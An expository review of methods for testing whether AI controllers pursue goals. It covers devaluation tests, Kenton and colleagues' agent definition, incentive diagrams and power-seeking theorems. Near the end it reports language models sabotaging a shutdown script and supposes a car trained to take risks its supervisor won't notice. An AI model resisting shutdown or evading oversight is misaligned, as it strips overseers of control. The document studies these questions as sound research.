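Published MEG scores for a deployed driving system, a commercial recommender or a game agent as large as AlphaGo are hard to find, and work on larger models has mostly used other measures. Even a perfect score on past behaviour would leave some uncertainty about what a system will do in future. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a system acts on an internal model of the world and derive bounds on what it might do in an environment where nobody has observed it. Within those bounds, data on its past behaviour are not enough to predict which action it will take.

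## Changing the environment and watching for adaptation

An experimenter can change the environment and watch whether a system's behaviour adapts. This shows what the system does when its actions have different consequences, which a record of its past behaviour can't show. Psychologists have tested animals this way since the early 1980s, and computer scientists have more recently based a definition of agency on the same idea.

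### Goals and habits in rats

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may be doing so to get a pellet. It may also have formed a habit, so that being in the box with the lever triggers the pressing and the pellet no longer matters. The two look the same as long as the pellets are good and keep coming.

Outcome devaluation is an experiment that separates them. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual design:

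1. The rat learns to press the lever for pellets.
2. In a separate stage, the experimenter gives the rat pellets and an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike them.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing.

A rat that was pressing to get the pellet presses less, while a rat pressing out of habit presses as much as before, even though it would reject a pellet if offered one. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so the sickness alone can't explain the difference.

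The last stage leaves out the food so that the rat can't discover by trial that pressing now brings something nasty. If it could, even a rat that pressed out of habit might eventually stop. Without food, the rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action as this combination of causal knowledge with the value of the outcome.

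Contingency degradation changes the causal link and leaves the food as good as ever. Once the rat has learned to press, pellets also start to arrive when it doesn't. The standard measure, which *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* applies to people, is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet 20% of the time when it presses and never when it doesn't, so ΔP is 0.2. If pellets also start to arrive 20% of the time when the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to zero and pressing gains it nothing. An animal that keeps track of what its action achieves will press less, even though food still follows a press as often as before.

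Long training tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits, but not reliably. Bouton reports that rats in one common procedure can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, while rats that earned pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054. The difference seems to depend partly on how predictable the reward is, since rats formed a habit when every tone brought at least one pellet but not when only half did. Habits also weakened when the experimenters moved the rats to a different box. The result of a devaluation test therefore applies to an animal with a particular training history in a particular place, and we should expect the same to be true of machines.

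### Devaluation for machines

Suppose a game agent has learned to collect coins worth ten points rather than gems worth five. A programmer makes the coins worthless, lets the agent learn this by starting it beside some coins, then switches learning off and returns the agent to its usual starting point. If it now heads for the gems, its choice depends on what the coins are worth, whereas if it still heads for the coins, it has something like a habit. In a contingency degradation test, the programmer would instead award the ten points just as often when the agent leaves the coins alone, and see whether it stops collecting them.

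A frozen policy that cannot detect either change will keep collecting coins, which shows only that it is frozen. The tests are more informative for training loops and for policies that can detect the change while they run.

In reinforcement learning, a model-free method estimates directly how much reward each action tends to bring. A model-based method learns what each action leads to and how good that outcome is, then uses this to work out the best action. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes the common view that goal-directed control is model-based and habit is model-free, which implies that a model-based system should pass a devaluation test. However, *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that more recent accounts attribute habits to repetition instead.

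The closest thing to a devaluation experiment on artificial agents is a test called Local Change Adaptation. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced it, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) improved it. The environment has two end points, with a reward of 4 for reaching the first and 2 for reaching the second. A one-way boundary surrounds the first, so an agent that crosses it can't get out before the round ends.

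1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment and learns to head for the first end point.
2. The reward there drops to 1. The agent keeps training, but always starts inside the boundary, so it sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The experimenters test it from starting points everywhere. From nearly all of them, the second end point is now the better one.

Nobody tells the agent that anything has changed. To do well, it has to combine the new reward with what it had already learned about the rest of the environment, much as the rat has to combine the sickness with what it had learned about the lever.

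Wan and colleagues first tried three simple model-based methods in a gridworld. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted to the change. One of the others updated its estimates only for the square it was standing on, so its estimates for squares beyond the boundary never changed. The third predicted two steps ahead, and its predictions held only if the agent kept behaving as before. A model-free method also failed, but it earned more than the two failed model-based methods because it kept going to the first end point and collecting 1, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. Failing the test is therefore not always a sign of habit, since some of the failures were closer to confusion.

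The same researchers then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that learn a model of their environment from images, on a simulated two-part arm. Neither adapted. Both learn from a large store of past experience. When the researchers kept the store, old records of the high reward led the system to overestimate the reward at the first end point. When they cleared it, the neural network forgot what it had learned about rewards elsewhere. Earlier work had found a similar failure in MuZero, a system that plans with a learned model and learns Atari games efficiently. A modified version of linear Dyna, an older and simpler algorithm, did adapt, coming close to the best possible score in another simulated task. These results show that learning a model of the environment isn't enough for a system to pass, but they cover only a few methods from 2022 and earlier, so they don't show how newer systems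 would do. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions of the test with random rewards, including one that also changes the effects of actions.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reports a simulation of contingency degradation. The simulated agent has a flexible policy and a simpler default policy, and its training favours behaviour with a short description. When free rewards began early, the agent soon responded less. After longer training, the default policy copied the rewarded behaviour more closely and responding declined more slowly, as in the animal experiments.

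Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, propose a fuller devaluation experiment for machines but haven't run it. One copy of an agent would train briefly and an identical copy at length. The experimenter would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent, and test both copies without feedback. Machines suit this experiment better than rats because two exact copies can differ only in what happens to them after copying. Schulz and Scheuber also warn that a simple task has many possible solutions, so behaviour in a devaluation test rules out few explanations. They would therefore also silence the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, if such a part exists and can be found.

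### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

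The rock also illustrates Kenton and colleagues' main objection to the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares descriptions of a system as a device and as an agent. The method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake an accidentally perfect object for an agent. Kenton and colleagues add that it can't work for a system that makes only one choice between two options, because the description of that choice is already as short as possible and a goal can't shorten it.

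Their own example is another mouse. It stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The expected utility of choosing right is

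pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and that of choosing left is 0.30. The experimenter now changes the ice or the cheese and gives the mouse enough trials to notice.

| Change | p | q | Utility of choosing right | Utility of choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mouse usually slips | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
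| Both of these | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese a little less often on the right | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A mouse that switches to the left when either the cheese or the ice changes is an agent by this definition. In the last two rows, the environment has changed but the best choice hasn't, so a mouse that keeps going right has not failed to adapt. Similarly, if a driving policy behaves the same on slightly worn tyres, experimenters can conclude little from that unless a good driver would have behaved differently.

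Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure for finding a system's decisions and utilities. Each variable has a mechanism, meaning the rule that determines it from its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond. Suppose the mechanism of some variable V responds to a change in the mechanism of another variable W. V is a decision and W is a utility if two conditions hold:

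- V's mechanism still responds when the experimenter stops W from affecting anything else.
- V's mechanism no longer responds when the experimenter stops V from affecting anything else.

The first condition identifies what the system values for its own sake, and the second tests whether the system is adapting to bring about a result. In the example, getting the cheese affects nothing further, so the first condition holds. The second also holds, because the mouse would have no reason to react to the location of the cheese if its choice had no effect on where it ended up. The choice is therefore a decision and getting the cheese is a utility. The mouse's position is not a utility, because the mouse cares about it only as a way to get the cheese. If the mouse got the cheese equally often wherever it stood, it would stop adjusting to the ice.

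The procedure provably gives the right answer under five assumptions, some of them demanding. The system must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between the variables. One assumption also rules out separate agents with the same utility, because the procedure would merge them into one. For example, it might identify a fleet of taxis trained on the whole fleet's revenue as a single agent.

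The answer also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model has no variable for cheese, it treats the mouse's position as a utility, as if the mouse liked being on the right for its own sake. Anyone looking for unintended goals in a trading algorithm could make the same mistake by omitting a variable for what the algorithm's holdings are meant to achieve.

Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure theoretically to a recommender that might influence its users. Economists do a related intervention when they force a pricing algorithm to deviate and watch its rivals.

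### Frozen policies and training loops

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent. But if the designers had known about the heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent under their definition. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A frozen policy generally isn't an agent, because it can't change when its actions start to have different effects, but the training process is one, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

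Narrow controllers with the same use can get different results on this test. A driving network with fixed parameters generally fails, but the training loop that produces each new version passes. A pricing algorithm that keeps learning from its sales also passes. A Go network that picks moves directly from the board fails, because it would play the same moves if the rules of capture changed. A recommender that retrains every night passes if it is tested over a week but fails if it is tested over an afternoon.

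Kenton and colleagues admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. There is a good practical reason to include it. If a driving company starts to penalise hard braking in training, the network already on the road won't change, but the training loop may find a new policy that looks further ahead, or one that brakes too late. Predicting how the next version will behave therefore requires studying what the loop optimises.

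For the thermostat, though, including the creation process looks more like an evasion. The thermostat passes only because its human designers adapt. A hammer would pass for the same reason, and we would learn nothing about the hammer itself. The result for the policy alone can also be falsely reassuring, because a frozen driving policy that acquired the wrong goal in training may pursue it competently through all kinds of traffic without any change to its parameters.

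The system's boundary seems most useful when it includes only the parts that adapt without human redesign. An automatic loop that finds a new policy when the consequences of actions change adapts by itself. If engineers have to notice the change and rewrite the reward, the adaptation is mostly theirs. Reporting results separately for the policy and the loop also helps, since one can pass while the other fails.

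Drawing an agent's boundary too narrowly can also hide an aim. Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies both as agents. The critic adapts to the environment because its objective is to predict reward accurately, and the actor adapts to the critic's estimates. Neither agent's own utility is the reward obtained. An analyst who modelled only the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its environment, whereas a coarser model that treats the two as a single agent shows that it is.

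Policies with memory are hard to classify as either frozen or learning. For example, a driving policy with fixed parameters might keep a record of recent events. If the car slowed less than usual the last few times it braked, the policy leaves longer gaps from then on. This policy hasn't changed if we describe it as one fixed rule from histories to actions. But if we describe it as a series of separate braking decisions, its rule for later decisions differs from its rule for earlier ones, and it has adapted to a change in what braking does. The second description seems fairer, because the mouse learns about the ice in the same way.

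A frozen policy with memory will adapt only to the kinds of change that its training prepared it for. It might cope with weak brakes but crash if someone reversed the steering. A program that searches through future moves is also somewhat flexible. Given the rules of a modified game, it would search through different positions and could choose different moves without retraining, although its evaluations of those positions might be poor. The claim that a frozen policy will fail after a change is therefore safe only for policies without memory or search. For other policies, the experimenter has to state which changes they can adapt to.

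### What an adaptable system must have learned

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it adapts well to a large enough set of changes in that environment. A causal model records which variables influence which and with what probabilities. Adapting well means keeping regret small, where regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of the system's own policy. The model is exact in almost all environments if the regret is zero, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

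The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the system switches from one choice to another. A simplified example is a trading algorithm that bets each day on whether a share will rise or fall and wins 1 if it is right. It is too small to move the price. Someone now tells it that, with probability s, an outside event will force the price down today, and that otherwise the market will behave as usual. The algorithm should bet on a rise for as long as

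(1 − s) × P(rise) > 0.5

If the system switches to betting on a fall at s = 0.375, it must be acting as if P(rise) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Richens and Everitt can combine changes to several variables to recover the causal links between them in the same way, including links between variables that the system never observes. They tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

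The result applies to systems that can adapt without retraining when given information about what has changed. A frozen policy could qualify if it takes a description of the change as input or infers the change from recent experience. If it copes with enough different changes, it contains the same information as a causal model, even if it looks like a long list of reflexes. A lane-keeping system that copes only with rain and worn tyres needs far less of that information.

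Richens and Everitt prove the theorem only for tasks in which the system's decision does not affect the environment. This covers the small trader and a program that classifies images, but not the mouse on the ice, a car in traffic or a game of Go. They expect the result can be extended to tasks in which the decision does affect the environment. The theorem also takes the utility as given. A causal model is useful for any goal that depends on the same variables, so evidence that a system has one doesn't show which goal the system pursues.

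### Equal scores, different behaviour

Success at a task is not enough to infer a goal, because very different controllers can get similar scores. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, collect examples. In one, Seyde and colleagues restricted controllers to two extremes, full on and full off. These controllers matched conventional ones on standard benchmarks, although such violent switching could damage a physical robot.

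In another case, Raffin and colleagues compared learned walking policies with simple oscillators, which produce a fixed rhythm and take no sensor input. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. Because they receive no feedback, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have denied that they had a purpose. They aren't agents by Kenton and colleagues' definition either, since a fixed rhythm can't respond to anything. A controller can therefore score competitively without being goal-directed.

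The same comparison shows that testing a system by disturbing it can also mislead. Adding sensor noise or moving from simulation to a real robot made the learned policies perform much worse, while the oscillators kept working. A tester who treated steadiness under disturbance as the sign of a goal would rank the oscillators, which follow a fixed rhythm, above a policy that can sense its surroundings. A better test would be a change that a fixed rhythm cannot handle, such as placing a wall across the path so that the robot has to turn.

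### Difficulty and inability

Changing an environment often makes the task harder, which makes a drop in performance difficult to interpret. In their grid study, Arghal and colleagues therefore used changes that preserve difficulty. Besides mirroring and rotating each grid, they flipped it along its diagonal or swapped the start and the goal. All four changes keep the grid size, wall density and shortest path length the same. They compared each grid with its own altered version, so differences between grids could not affect the result. A drop in performance would have meant that the model was relying on accidental features of the layout. The diagonal flips and swaps made no significant difference either.

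The method should transfer easily to narrow controllers. An experimenter could rotate a Go board, or multiply all the costs, prices and customers' budgets in a simulated market by ten. Mirroring a street is trickier, because the task stays equally hard only if the traffic also switches sides and the car has learned to drive on both. The system's training would also matter, because a Go network already trained on every position in all its rotations would pass easily, and its passing would be little evidence that it had goals.

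Arghal and colleagues also changed what an action leads to. When a locked door blocked the way, the model picked up the key in every run, compared with 17% of runs when there was no door. This change resembles contingency degradation, and the model adapted to it by reading a description of the new grid, with its parameters fixed. But it still showed some preference for keys it didn't need. When a grid offered two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

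A system may also fail to adapt because it didn't notice the change or couldn't do what the new situation required. The better experiments check for these causes. A rat with a habit rejects the devalued pellet when someone offers it, which shows that it learned to dislike the pellet. Wan and colleagues don't judge a system that never mastered the original task. They also add a phase in which the system trains on the new rewards from everywhere in the environment, to see whether it can learn the new task at all. PlaNet and DreamerV2 did poorly even in this phase if they kept their old experience, so part of their problem was difficulty learning from any change in reward.

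Everitt and colleagues go furthest in separating inability from unwillingness, which here means having an ability and not using it. For the two-block tower task, they ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that always picks the two blocks that seem tallest and errs as much in measuring them as the language model did when measuring was its only task. If the language model built lower towers than the simulated builder, it was not making full use of its ability to measure. One model also did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, so inability can't have been the whole explanation.

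An engineer can't encourage a driving policy to try harder, but can use a simulator to build scenes where the outcome depends on a single ability. Suppose a car passes cyclists too closely in heavy traffic. The engineer could first test it on an empty road with one cyclist, to measure how accurately it judges the distance and how well it steers around. A simulation could then use those errors to predict how much room the car would leave in traffic if it used both abilities fully. If the car leaves less room than predicted, and even less when a wide pass would slow it down, poor sensing alone doesn't explain the close passes.

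This method needs a task that divides cleanly into parts, and it assumes that the parts demand less goal-directedness than the whole. It also measures only how well a system pursues the specified goal. Everitt and colleagues note that a language model might take few measurements because its training also rewarded short answers. Likewise, a car that appears able to give cyclists room but doesn't may be very good at pursuing another goal, such as arriving on time.

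### One thermostat, several verdicts

The formal tests can give conflicting results for even the simplest controller. In one example, an idealised thermostat is set to 20 degrees. At ten moments during the day the room is clearly too cold or too warm, and each time the thermostat correctly switches the heating on or off.

Orseau and colleagues treat this thermostat as a borderline case. Its mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally simple, so the probability that it is an agent is near one half, and small changes in how the observer weights the descriptions could move it above or below that.

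The thermostat gets the highest possible MEG score. Suppose the utility function gives a point each time the room moves towards 20 degrees. Only one of the two options is right at each moment and the thermostat always takes it, so ten choices give 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. The score would be lower if both options were equally good at some moments. This result differs from the first because MEG compares the goal's predictions with those of random switching, which are very poor, rather than with those of a mechanical description, which are perfect.

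The thermostat fails the tests that involve changing its environment. If the occupants move out and a warm room is no longer worth anything, it keeps heating. If someone disconnects the heater, it keeps switching with no effect. If someone alters the heater so that it cools, the thermostat makes a cold room colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count it as an agent unless they include its designers.

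Turning the dial down to 16 degrees changes the thermostat's rule, but this fails the second of the two conditions, so it doesn't count as adaptation to a new goal. The rule changes in the same way when the heater is disconnected and the switch affects nothing, so the response to the dial doesn't depend on any effect on the room.

A slightly cleverer thermostat could check whether the room warmed up after it switched the heating on, and reverse its rule if the room got colder. It would adapt to the altered heater without help from its designers. With a normal heater, it would make the same ten choices as the simple thermostat and get the same MEG score.

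## Telling an instrumental step from a side effect

A cleaning robot flattens the carpet as it drives and charges its battery when it docks. Only the charged battery helps it clean more floor. To show that the robot docks in order to clean, an experimenter has to find out whether it would keep docking if docking no longer helped it clean.

### Incentives in a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram is a map of a decision problem, with arrows running from causes to effects. MacDermott and colleagues divide its variables into decisions, utilities (which add up to the system's utility function) and chance variables, which cover everything else. If the robot's utility is the area of floor it cleans, two chains of arrows start from its decision to dock:

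- docking → battery charge → floor cleaned
- docking → time left for cleaning → floor cleaned

An arrow also runs from the robot's route to the state of the carpet, but no arrow leads on from there.

Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues used these diagrams in *Agent Incentives*, a 2021 paper, to define an instrumental control incentive. The definition covers a system that makes a single decision and makes it optimally. Such a system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for some alternative choice d,

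E[U, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]

Here E[U] is the expected utility of the system's actual choice, and on the left-hand side that choice keeps all its effects except those that work through X. Suppose the robot docks as usual, but its battery ends up as empty as if it had stayed away. The robot would then clean less floor, so it has an incentive to control the battery's charge. If the carpet instead ends up as it would have been had the robot stayed away, the robot cleans just as much floor.

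A diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility, so many variables are easy to rule out. But the chain doesn't guarantee an incentive. If the battery lasted a week, the robot would gain nothing today by docking during its shift. The incentive is also a property of the task, so it shows what an ideal robot would have reason to do. A badly trained robot might ignore its battery, or dock for some reason that the diagram leaves out.

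### A robot with an unlimited battery

To test a real robot, an experimenter can change the task so that the intermediate step no longer leads to the reward, then see whether the robot stops taking that step. This is much like the contingency degradation test for rats, applied to a step in the middle of a task.

In an invented example, engineers train a cleaning robot with a reward of one point per square metre cleaned. It cleans 10 square metres a minute for 35 minutes, docks for five minutes to recharge, and does this 12 times in an eight-hour shift, which earns it 4,200 points. If it never docked, the battery would run out after 35 minutes and the robot would earn 350. The engineers then fit a battery that never runs down. Each visit to the charger now loses the robot 50 points and gains it nothing, so the best policy is to never dock and earn 4,800.

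Suppose the visits stop at once, while the robot's policy is still frozen. The robot may have been docking in order to keep cleaning, but a reflex could give the same result. If the robot's rule is to dock whenever the gauge falls below 20%, a gauge that always reads full will never trigger it. The engineers can check this by making the gauge fall as before while a separate signal indicates that the battery can't run out. A robot that follows only the gauge will still make its 12 visits. If the robot stays away, it is probably using information about what charging achieves, provided it learned the signal's meaning in some other task. If it had trained at this job with the signal on and an unlimited battery, it could have learned a second reflex.

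If the visits stop only after retraining, the training loop responds to what charging achieves, but the frozen policy doesn't. The policy may have had something like a habit, or it may have come to pursue docking as an end in itself. Retraining would remove either one, because the visits lose the robot 600 points a shift. To distinguish them, the engineers could block the usual way to the charger before retraining. A robot with a fixed habit would probably get stuck, while one that pursued docking would look for another route. They should also retrain a second copy for just as long with the ordinary battery. If its visits stop too, the unlimited battery didn't cause the change.

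If the visits never stop, there are several possible explanations:

- The charger may stand at the end of a corridor that the robot has to clean anyway, so that docking is partly a side effect of its route. Moving the charger would show this.
- The reward may include a bonus for docking that everyone has forgotten about.
- The visits may cost too little for training to remove them. At five minutes each they take up an eighth of the shift. At five seconds each, all 12 would cost 10 points out of 4,800, and a program learning from noisy results might never pick that up.
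- The robot may never skip a visit during retraining, in which case it collects no evidence that skipping one is better.

So a step that continues after the cut isn't necessarily a side effect or a goal in its own right. The number of visits can also fall without reaching zero. If a robot that docked twelve times a shift still docks three times after thorough retraining, the battery probably accounts for the nine visits that stopped and something else for the three that remain.

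### Means that look like ends

Without an experiment of this kind, behaviour sometimes can't distinguish a means from an end. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues identifies one such situation. Let D be a system's decisions, T an outcome it might be aiming at, and S a set of intermediate variables. If S screens off D from T, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

The intermediate variables S screen off D from the outcome T if, once we know S, knowing D adds no information about T. The goal-directedness score for a set of variables is the highest that any utility function over them achieves. So when S screens off D from T, the system looks at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. A terminal goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and MacDermott and colleagues call this special kind of instrumental goal "pseudo-terminal".

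Suppose a simulated car always drives along the same stretch of motorway and earns a reward only for leaving at a certain exit. It leaves if and only if it is in the right-hand lane when it reaches the exit. The car's earlier steering affects whether it leaves only through the lane it ends up in, so the goal of being in the right-hand lane predicts the steering at least as well as the goal of leaving the motorway. An observer who didn't know about the exit could reasonably conclude that the car's goal was to be in the right-hand lane.

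Not every means looks like a goal in this way. The mouse that always finds the cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, scores 0.69 for getting the cheese but zero for being on the right. It goes left just as often, so no fixed preference between the two squares predicts its moves better than a coin toss. The mouse's position doesn't screen off its choice from the result, because the location of the cheese influences both the choice and the result. The theorem applies where a rational system needs the intermediate variables to take the same values whatever the circumstances, like the car that always needs the right-hand lane.

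This suggests two ways to separate the car's possible goals. The experimenter could add trips with exits on the left. A car that aims for the exit would then move left, if it had learned to take different exits. The experimenter could also let cars exit from any lane. If the car still moves right, it might have a habit or a real preference for that lane, and the experimenter would need to run the same further checks as with the robot.

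The theorem also means that testers don't have to follow a system far into the future to find evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent with a goal for next week must also look as if it has a goal for tomorrow. A trading algorithm that aims at its profit for the quarter should therefore get a high score for goal-directedness towards tomorrow's market prices and its own holdings, provided today's trades can affect that profit only through those prices and holdings. But testers couldn't tell from that score that the algorithm was aiming at the end of the quarter.

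### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some steps are useful for so many goals that we can expect a system to take them even if we don't know its goal. For example, charging its battery helps a robot whether its goal is to clean floors or deliver parcels. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Omohundro and Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates. The usual examples include survival, resources and information, and Tarsney suggests that many if not all of them are forms of power.

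Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized the idea in their 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They proved that in many Markov decision processes (MDPs), most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Suppose one action leads to a single end state, and another leads to a junction from which the system can reach any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states. In 18 of them, the highest reward lies beyond the junction, so going to the junction is optimal for three quarters of the assignments.

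This is a result about rewards picked without regard to training. A trained system may not pursue the reward it received, and training also narrows down the goals it is likely to have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the goals compatible with training, meaning all the reward functions under which the system's behaviour in training was optimal. The system then enters a state that it never visited in training, where it can either shut itself down or carry on. Their proof works by swapping rewards, and with made-up numbers it goes like this:

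1. Suppose that under one of these goals, shutting down is the best choice. The shutdown state is worth 5, which the system collects once. Carrying on leads to a state worth 0.3 per step, where the system can stay for ever.
2. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying for ever counts as 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 visits, so it is worth 3. Shutting down is worth more.
3. Now swap the two rewards. Shutting down is worth 0.3 and staying is worth 50, so the best choice is to carry on.
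4. The system visited neither state in training, so the swapped goal fits its training exactly as well as the original goal did.

If n states allow such a swap, each goal that favours shutting down has n counterparts that favour carrying on, and no two goals share a counterpart. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour carrying on, which is at least 80% when there are four such states.

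A state allows a swap if the system can keep returning to it and the discounted visits add up to more than one. If a system reaches a state on its tenth step and returns every ten steps after that, the visits add up to about 0.6 with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 9.6 with a factor of 0.99, so the state qualifies only with the second factor. The more weight a system gives to the future, the larger the proportion of goals that favour carrying on.

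Krakovna and Kramar assume that the system has learned a goal, drawn at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume that the states and actions are finite, no reward is negative, the discount factor is high, and the system can't get back from the new state to any state it knew in training. Several of these assumptions fit narrow controllers badly. A taxi on an unfamiliar street can usually drive back to a familiar one. With negative rewards, such as losing a point for every second of a trip, ending the trip early can be the best choice. The random draw also seems doubtful, because learning algorithms find some goals far more easily than others.

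The theorem also treats shutting down as one of the system's own actions. A lane-keeping program has no such action, since it only sets the steering and speed. If nothing it does affects whether someone switches it off, it has no instrumental control incentive on the switch, and its MEG score for staying on is zero. The same is true of resources and training that its actions can't affect. The theorems are therefore no reason to expect such a controller to protect itself, whatever goal it has learned.

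But someone has to check that the connection is missing, because it can be indirect. A trading algorithm's orders change how much capital it has left, and it can't trade without any. Keeping some money in reserve is useful for almost any trading goal, so the algorithm's owners presumably want that too. A less obvious case would be a self-driving car that trains with a human supervisor on board. If the car loses its later rewards whenever the supervisor takes over, training favours driving that doesn't provoke a takeover. This could mean driving more smoothly or taking risks that the supervisor is unlikely to notice. Engineers could remove this connection by retraining the car in a simulator where the supervisor takes over at random, whatever the car does, and then see whether its driving changes.

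### How much the idea predicts

Some philosophers doubt that the theorems support larger claims about AI. According to Tarsney, Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* finds no strong support in the theorems for worries about existential risk from AI. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that there are convergent instrumental goals but doesn't think power is one of them. Gallow also warns against making power useful by definition, as happens if it means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up.

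Tarsney tries to state the idea more generally, without assuming that the system maximises a discounted sum of rewards. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and it has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over the final outcomes. Its preferences are random, so it is equally likely to value any outcome, and any pattern of preferences is possible except indifference to everything. Tarsney calls a goal "strictly" convergent if such an agent is always more likely than not to choose the option that serves that goal.

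In this framework, an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does and something more. Survival is such an option, with some idealisation, because an agent that survives could usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened without it. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that option and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. This willingness to take risks is a prediction about behaviour, which is part of Tarsney's answer to the charge of triviality.

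The limits arise because most real choices involve trade-offs, where each option closes off something the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options and still predict what an agent with random goals will probably do. The proof uses a choice between two options. When there are four outcomes, Option A lets the agent rule out one and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. The table shows the expected utility of each option if a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

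| The agent's goals | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four outcomes are good | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Only one outcome is good | 0.33 | 0.50 |

We can't say which option gives an agent more useful power until we know something about its goals. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Tarsney expects the idea to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. It may predict relatively little about agents in a world where power is widely spread and they must give up a lot to pursue it. An algorithm that sets one shop's prices is much closer to the second kind of agent. But its builders know what they rewarded, so they can make more specific predictions than they could for an agent with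 random goals.

In the post *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (October 2026), Arepo argues that writers have used the term so vaguely that it may never have made any meaningful prediction about the real world, and that its definition probably can't be repaired. Arepo thinks even the best interpretation they can find describes AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should. They recommend a more grounded framework instead, though they disclaim expertise and call the post a work in progress.

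The charge of vagueness is fair for many informal versions of the idea, but Tarsney had given exact definitions more than a year earlier. The definitions do less to answer the complaint about prediction, since Tarsney agrees that we often can't use the idea to predict which option an agent will choose. Neither problem has to affect the tests of narrow controllers. "The robot docks because charging lets it clean more floor" is a definite claim about one robot, and testing the robot with an unlimited battery could show that the claim is false.

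For a long time there was little evidence of power-seeking beyond theory. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence for existential risk from misaligned, power-seeking AI found strong evidence that systems exploit flaws in their stated objectives, but no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' intentions. The best-known results since then concern language models. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models had sabotaged a script meant to shut them down partway through a set of maths problems. Those models could read about the shutdown and edit files on the computer, which a lane-keeping program or a simple pricing rule can't do. The closest evidence from narrow systems is much milder and comes from games, where some agents have collected keys they didn't need or learned to use objects as tools.

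## Experiments on game-playing agents

Games are convenient for testing whether a controller has goals, because anyone with the code can do everything the formal tests require: read off the policy, rebuild the levels, retrain the agent and inspect its network.

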